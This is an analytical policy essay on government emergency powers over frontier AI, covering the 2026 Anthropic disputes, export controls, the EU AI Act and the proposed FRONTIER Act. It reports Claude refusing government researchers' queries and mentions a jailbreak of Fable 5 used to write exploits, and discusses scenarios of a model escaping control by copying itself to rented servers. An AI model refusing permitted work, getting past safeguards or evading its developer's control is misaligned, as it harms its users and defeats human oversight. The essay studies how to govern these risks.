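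During the Biden administration, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to report regularly on their safety-test results and their measures against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which some conservatives thought was the wrong legal basis. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Like automatic draft registration, the rule would have drawn largely on records that already existed.

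The equivalent of supplies is the technical means to find and stop the computers that run a dangerous model. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technological readiness of 35 measures for restricting AI. They found no technological obstacle to 15, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers. Another eight, including chips that can reliably report their own location, lacked even working prototypes. These estimates are preliminary, and a measure that is technically ready may not exist anywhere yet. Inspectors need to know where the chips are before an emergency, and the team warns that tracking them will get harder the longer governments wait.

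Governments could copy the airline contracts by letting a developer bid for public AI work only if it had agreed to share its logs and rehearse a shutdown. Winter and Bullock similarly propose making compliance with security requirements a condition of federal grants and contracts. This would work only if government business was valuable enough to the developer. A shutdown would also interrupt the developer's main source of income, whereas airlines can carry troops with the planes they already fly.

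Testing new models gives CAISI and AISI regular practice at finding dangers, but not at ordering a company to stop. Some proposed AI emergency laws would require drills for this. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to write CAISI into law and give it more money and a wider mandate. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 will also need all five parts, none of which an announcement alone provides.

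### Building capacity before choosing rules

*Radical Optionality* makes the most direct case for paying for this capacity now. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and this could begin within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- Their military importance will eventually require some government oversight.
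- Institutions capable of that oversight take years to build.

They would therefore put preparation before heavy rules, starting with reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, model testing, better security against theft, and hiring. These measures would cost taxpayers money but, in their view, barely slow innovation.

Winter and Bullock use a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, to show how quickly a detailed rule can become outdated. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it exaggerates how far DeepSeek's costs fell below the threshold, but a fixed threshold would still have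 become outdated. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

They go further and argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. They reason that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be justified because so much is at stake. This argument is too broad, since it would support almost any project with a small claimed chance of success. It also doesn't help governments choose between projects that compete for the same few experts.

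People who want strict rules immediately can object that capacity alone stops nothing. Winter and Bullock reply that much stricter laws have no realistic chance of passing soon, so supporters of such laws should back preparation in the meantime. They made that judgment in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. They also acknowledge that a company could probably have released a model as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos legally and without warning. A well-staffed institute that discovered such a plan could only warn people, unless a standby power or some other law let the government act.

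### Planning from capabilities

In capability-based planning, a government chooses between preparations by working out what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues apply this method to four kinds of AI emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

For each kind, the team chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. This stops planners from writing eight versions of the crisis they already fear. The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment".

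In one possible scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. For each capability, a rater would ask:

1. Does this scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government put it in place in time without preparing?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help?
5. How much harm would it do to others?

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities. The gap between what the government would need and what it could improvise was 62 percent in loss-of-control scenarios, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Existing health and security agencies could handle part of the last two, but no comparable institutions exist for a model that has escaped its developer's control.

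The ranking of capabilities depended partly on what the government wanted. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios. Containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination is therefore useful in most emergencies but rarely enough by itself, and the ability to cut off a model can be decisive, though it is needed less often.

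A government could act on the coordination finding cheaply. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking the contacts it would need among developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Britain could do this through its existing annual assessment of 23 national response capabilities, though its risk register treats AI as a long-term problem rather than a possible sudden emergency.

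The pilot is better evidence for the method than for the rankings, since a full version would need thousands of expert judgments. The researchers also assumed a generally competent government and did not check what capacity any real government has. The method does not specify a trigger, so a legislature can use it to decide which capabilities to fund but not when officials should use them.

### An agency that looks for emergencies

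An agency built for emergencies may start to see them where there are none. Its budget depends on people believing in the danger, and its staff will want to use their training. An official who misses a real catastrophe will also probably suffer more than one who raises a false alarm. Winter and Bullock accept this concern as legitimate.

They answer that testing models, collecting reports and hiring experts give officials few opportunities for abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the rest. They left broader emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its opponents. This is a good defense of a testing institute, but not of an agency that can halt a model. The promise of supervision is also optimistic, because Congress has neglected the reviews that the National Emergencies Act requires.

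The upkeep calculation should include the cost of needless activations. In the invented example, a mistaken order costing $10 billion once every 14 years would cancel out the $700 million yearly benefit.

In the United States, readiness has not always led to use. Presidents have steadily found new purposes for the Defense Production Act, but the Selective Service System has kept its registration list since 1980 without drafting anyone. One likely reason is that the agency cannot start a draft itself. An AI agency could work the same way, keeping the records, running the tests and organizing the drills while other officials decided whether to activate the power. If it also had useful work every year, such as testing models before release, it would not need an emergency to justify its budget.

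## Existing powers turned on AI companies in 2026

The Trump administration acted against the AI developer Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026. Congress had given the administration no emergency power over frontier models, so officials relied on laws about military production, sabotaged equipment and exports. The European Union had powers written for AI models but could not use them until August.

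### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

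In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it.

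Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

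Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation but did not invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply.

### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

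The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but his analysis gives the government's arguments considerable weight.

| Possible demand | Government's argument | Anthropic's argument | Government's position |
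|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Agencies already use priority orders for software | None was needed, since this was not in dispute | Strong |
| Supply Claude without the two contractual limits | It is the same model on different terms, and the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary | The limits are part of the service, and Anthropic sells no version without them | Contested, but arguably the better one |
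| Retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards | The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and the order would force the company to express values it rejects | Weaker |

The regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government has barely used the power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War, so courts have few past cases to guide them.

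Rozenshtein's closest comparison for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. In that case the government relied on an old procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic.

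Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. Other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Switzerland's threat to restructure Credit Suisse worked because the bank's directors knew exactly what shareholders would lose. The Pentagon's threat was vague, and Anthropic could reasonably think it might win in court.

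### One dispute under two supply-chain laws

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes that let the Pentagon keep compromised products out of its systems. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 Act as rarely used. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

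Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly everything. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it relied mainly on a lack of trust in Anthropic.

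Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Hegseth's earlier threat to declare Anthropic's product essential counted against him, because he could hardly have believed that the company was a saboteur while proposing this.

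The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Fox News reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

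On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor. Claude had once refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and the majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. Unlike the majority, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

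The refusals were apparently those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

The D.C. Circuit also found that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures but treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On free speech, it held that the failed contract negotiations, not Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the designation. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same events.

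The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier that can say no. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by choosing another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning extends. It asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

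On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Lin's injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can still use the 2018 Act to exclude Anthropic from its contracts.

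During COVID-19, British ministers avoided the limits in their 2004 emergency law by using a different statute. The Pentagon went further and used two statutes at once, so it needed to win under only one. The stricter definition in section 3252 therefore protected Anthropic much less than Congress might have expected.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched two models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, a related model particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities, was for governments and selected companies. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model.

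The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs an export license for a particular item without first publishing a general rule. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

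Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

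Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

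The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and had used it to find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter did not explain the specific concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

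Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but others also objected to the restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift them. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued in its complaint that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

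The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's license requirement. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post, which cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to Bove (2026), he also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

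In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. It also added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI, the federal testing center, judged the filter "extraordinarily strong". The order improved safety, though the filter's success against one technique is little evidence that it would block another.

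Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented Legion, complains that he set no criteria for reimposing them and gave Anthropic's customers no say. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. As a result, no court ruled on the order. A later challenge would also be harder because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court.

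### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet certain duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It has four main steps available:

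1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by sending an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.
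3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first two steps resemble ordinary supervision. The power to recall a model is more like a standby power, because the Commission would use it only when something had gone wrong. The routine steps give the AI Office information and practice before it needs them. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department had no comparable procedure.

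The trigger for a recall is surprisingly loose. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a model be restricted or recalled if this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act attaches its most specific condition to a milder measure. Before the Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer could challenge a recall in the EU's courts, and the general principle that EU measures must be proportionate would help it.

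Slowness is a bigger weakness. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, and it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting access or measures. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. These steps suit a model with poor safeguards better than one that is spreading between servers. The Commission also enforces its requests with fines, which do not switch a model off.

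The Act covers models that developers place on the European market, so it probably would not cover a model that an American company was still testing internally. A recalled model would also remain available elsewhere unless the developer chose to withdraw it worldwide.

There is no public sign that the Commission has restricted or recalled a model under Article 93. This is weak evidence that it won't, because the power was less than four months old in late November 2026 and developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

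### Voluntary arrangements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export-control letter. It directed officials to create a process for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The August 1 deadline passed without public confirmation that the process existed.

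There was a strong legal reason to make the arrangement voluntary. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) had reviewed the likely statutes in *Kicking the Tires* and concluded that none clearly authorized the president to require testing before release. For instance, making a company hand over a model would stretch the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. In March, Ball had joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

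Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary test by CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber danger, officials could use an existing standby power in the Homeland Security Act. It requires a finding that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", and it opens a fund to help companies and governments strengthen their defenses. This power fits a dangerous hacking model better than the export regulations do because it protects the likely victims, although it would not stop a release.

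The voluntary system soon became less voluntary. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI complied with a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company described this as a short-term step toward a repeatable process. The request was hard to refuse because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, and the administration could impose a license within hours.

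On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from Pentagon contracts and a day before the Pentagon's deadline for ending all business with the company.

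These arrangements could give officials some of the information they would need to make a future finding. But they do not let officials act against a company that stops cooperating, which is when an emergency power would matter most.

### Fast action under unsuitable rules

The strongest argument for using existing powers is that officials had no other option. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, faster than Congress could have passed a law and probably faster than the EU could have finished an evaluation. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, an 18-day interruption would have been a small harm by comparison.

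But the order stopped the models only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. Its trigger concerned foreign military intelligence, and it excluded people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate the two groups, an American criminal using the jailbreak would have kept access. Once developers can check nationality quickly, the same order will no longer shut a model down. It also would not stop a model that had escaped control inside an American company, unless officials could show that the model had reached a foreigner.

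The problem in the Pentagon's case was that laws against sabotage gave Hegseth a way to punish a supplier over a contract dispute, and the courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other developers have reason to suspect that the government will use its next national-security finding to settle a disagreement. That suspicion would make them slower to share bad news about their own models, which would do some harm to everyone else.

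On August 3, five senators asked the administration which standards and laws it uses to restrict models, which agencies decide, and how a company can ask them to reconsider. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. A standby statute would have to specify all of this before anyone used it. In a June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

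## Emergency powers written for AI

On July 23, 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government stop a frontier model under a law written for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bills came about six weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In November, a panel of experts in California recommended a similar power for state officials. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December.

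The most detailed design is section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sets rules for every step from the initial finding to the final appeal. The Act's lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

### The finding of imminent catastrophic risk

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

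- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list covers both misuse and loss of control, so the drafters did not have to guess which kind of emergency would come first. Lawful federal government activity is exempt, so an agency's lawful use of a model could not trigger an order.

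The bill defines "imminent" much more loosely than ordinary usage does. An imminent catastrophic risk is any "present or impending catastrophic risk", which covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition includes both a model that is currently copying itself between servers and one that has been on sale for a year with a small but real chance of helping someone build a weapon.

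The rest of the bill assumes that models of the second kind will stay on sale. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk. The emergency finding doesn't weigh benefits against risk, so a model could pass its regular assessment and still meet the trigger for a shutdown. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly to give the word some effect. The drafters could make the meaning clear by requiring that serious harm be likely within a stated period. The cyber-incident power in the Homeland Security Act comes closer to this because it applies when a significant incident is likely to occur imminently.

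There is also a small gap in what an order can restrict. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions a developer's storage of a model, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of theft. But the Secretary can restrict only development, deployment and internal use. If a company had stopped using a dangerous model but still kept it on a badly protected server, the Secretary could order little under section 8.

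The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Officials must review the threshold at least every two years, but they can only raise it, which narrows the law's coverage. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, the law will not cover those models unless Congress amends it.

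### One decision-maker and several advisers

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. He must also consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom he appoints, but he can use the power without that official's agreement.

If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, he must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding. But Section 8 doesn't require him to publish any methods, so a Secretary who never did could skip the assessment. A deadline for publishing them would close this gap and give developers some idea of what officials would look for.

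The bill provides for technical advice from outside the government. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization. Commerce would license these organizations, and they could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider issuing an order, but the verifier could not require or veto one.

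Verifiers would have conflicting incentives. Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be too risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report any doubt. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct, which it defines by reference to the PREP Act, the law that shields vaccine makers. But the developer pays the verifier's fee. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters. If an emergency power relies on verifiers for warnings, they may therefore give too many or too few.

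### An order from day to day

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" of the risk. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. In that case, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the developer that chance soon afterwards.

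The order must name the developer and the model, and describe what is creating the risk. It must also state the restrictions, the time allowed for compliance, the conditions for lifting the order, and any corrective action that would remove the danger. Under these rules, Anthropic would have received the explanation it said was missing from the June export-control letter.

The restrictions can be narrow. The Secretary could bar certain users from a model, prohibit one use, or allow access only while a particular safeguard is working. He could have asked directly for a filter against the Fable 5 jailbreak, without excluding foreigners.

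The table shows the timeline for an order that the Secretary issues and serves on the same day, assuming each side uses nearly all the time it has.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once. |
| 3 | The Secretary must have sent the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees. |
| 10 | The developer must have asked for an expedited hearing if it wants one. |
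| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided, if the request arrived on day 10. |
| 44 | The Secretary makes the full finding and issues a final order. |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed if no final order had replaced it. |
| 134 | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary has renewed it. |
| 224 | The first renewal lapses, if it ran for the full 90 days. |

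A developer can speed this up by asking for a hearing. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after his decision, on day 38 at the latest. If he decides on day 10, the order lapses on day 17. A final order must be ready by the time the provisional order lapses.

The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional order was in force, and only after deciding on any hearing request. If he hadn't issued a final order by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and he could no longer issue a final one. He also couldn't issue another provisional order against substantially similar activity unless the facts were materially different. By contrast, Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary renew an emergency on the same facts.

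Final orders are easier to extend. The Secretary can renew one any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, if he makes a new finding based on current facts. This is stricter than the one-sentence renewals of the opioid emergency, because each renewal needs written reasons and a developer can challenge it in court. But the official who issued the order still decides whether to continue it, and Congress does not vote on renewals.

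The developer can also at any time ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. He must lift it, in whole or in part, once the developer has met the stated conditions or the danger has passed. If he refuses a request, he can quickly dismiss later ones that raise nothing substantially new.

### Six weeks without ordinary court review

Courts could not review a provisional order on ordinary legal grounds until Commerce issued a final one. On the schedule above, the developer would wait 44 days to argue to a judge that the Secretary had misread the evidence or the statute. If the provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, the developer might never get a ruling. The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before the developer could seek this review.

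The developer instead gets a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary must show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary may choose who conducts the hearing. A company would get more information from this process than Anthropic got in June, but it would not get an independent judge.

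The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to argue that Congress had delegated too much power. The exception is less useful against a Secretary who uses a valid power to punish a critic. Anthropic won in California partly because it persuaded Judge Rita Lin that the government had retaliated against its speech. That was a challenge to a particular decision, and the exception seems to cover only challenges to the law itself. Judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has shut out a constitutional claim entirely, so a court might find a way to hear it. An exception for any claim that an order violates the Constitution would be simpler.

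The delay is partly justified, because officials may have only fragments of evidence in the first days, and a judge who suspended an order by mistake could allow a catastrophe. But an AI law could borrow the Dodd-Frank Act's 24-hour court review for a narrow question, such as whether the events the Secretary describes took place, which a judge could answer without predicting what the model would do next.

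A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit. Using one court would prevent conflicting rulings like those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but it would make every developer depend on the judges of one circuit.

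### Whom an order would bind

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and helps them continue the restricted activity. It would probably bind a cloud provider that kept running the developer's model after learning of the order. The developer could not avoid the order by renaming or modifying the model, because an order normally covers modified versions and new models trained largely on the original's outputs.

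An order to the developer would not cover an independent company that had copied the model, because that company would not be acting together with the developer. The Secretary would have to issue a separate order, and could do so only if that company was itself a frontier developer. The same problem would arise with a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, were already public, because thousands of people could be running it without any connection to the company that trained it.

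Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted the full 45 days could cost $450 million. Willful violations carry up to ten years in prison. The Defense Production Act's fine for disobeying a Title I order is $10,000, which a large company could treat as a business expense. The prospect of prison would probably do more than the daily penalty to make executives take an AI order seriously.

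These provisions don't ensure that a company can comply with an order. The bill requires developers to publish plans for responding to serious incidents, but section 8 doesn't require them to build or test a way to stop a model quickly. The Secretary would set a timeline for compliance in the order, and might learn only then that the company couldn't meet it.

### The only legal route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any restriction outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

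During COVID-19, British ministers avoided one law's limits by using another. The clause would keep officials from avoiding section 8's limits in the same way, most obviously by using the Defense Production Act or the export regulations.

The exclusivity clause applies only when officials impose a restriction "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June restrictions partly by the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services. He could give that reason again and argue that the clause does not apply. The developer would reply that the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, and a court would have to decide which explanation to believe. Judges often avoid questions about an official's true motives, but the words "substantial part" would help the developer, which would not have to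 prove that the stated reason was false.

The loose definition of "imminent" makes the emergency power easier to use, but it also widens the range of dangers for which the exclusivity clause rules out using other laws. If nearly any present danger counts as imminent, officials would find it harder to claim that they were acting on a lesser danger under another statute. A narrower trigger would need a separately worded exclusivity clause to keep this protection.

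Informal pressure is harder to prevent. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June after a government request. The bill covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include such a request. But a request was never enforceable, so making it unenforceable changes little, and a company that has chosen to cooperate is unlikely to sue.

### Years without an order

Section 8 has no sunset clause, so the power would last until Congress repealed it. The Secretary would report to four committees at least twice a year on his use of the power and any changes to his published methods. Unlike reports under the National Emergencies Act, these would be required even in years when he issued no order. The reports wouldn't have to cover drills, staffing or orders the Secretary considered but didn't issue.

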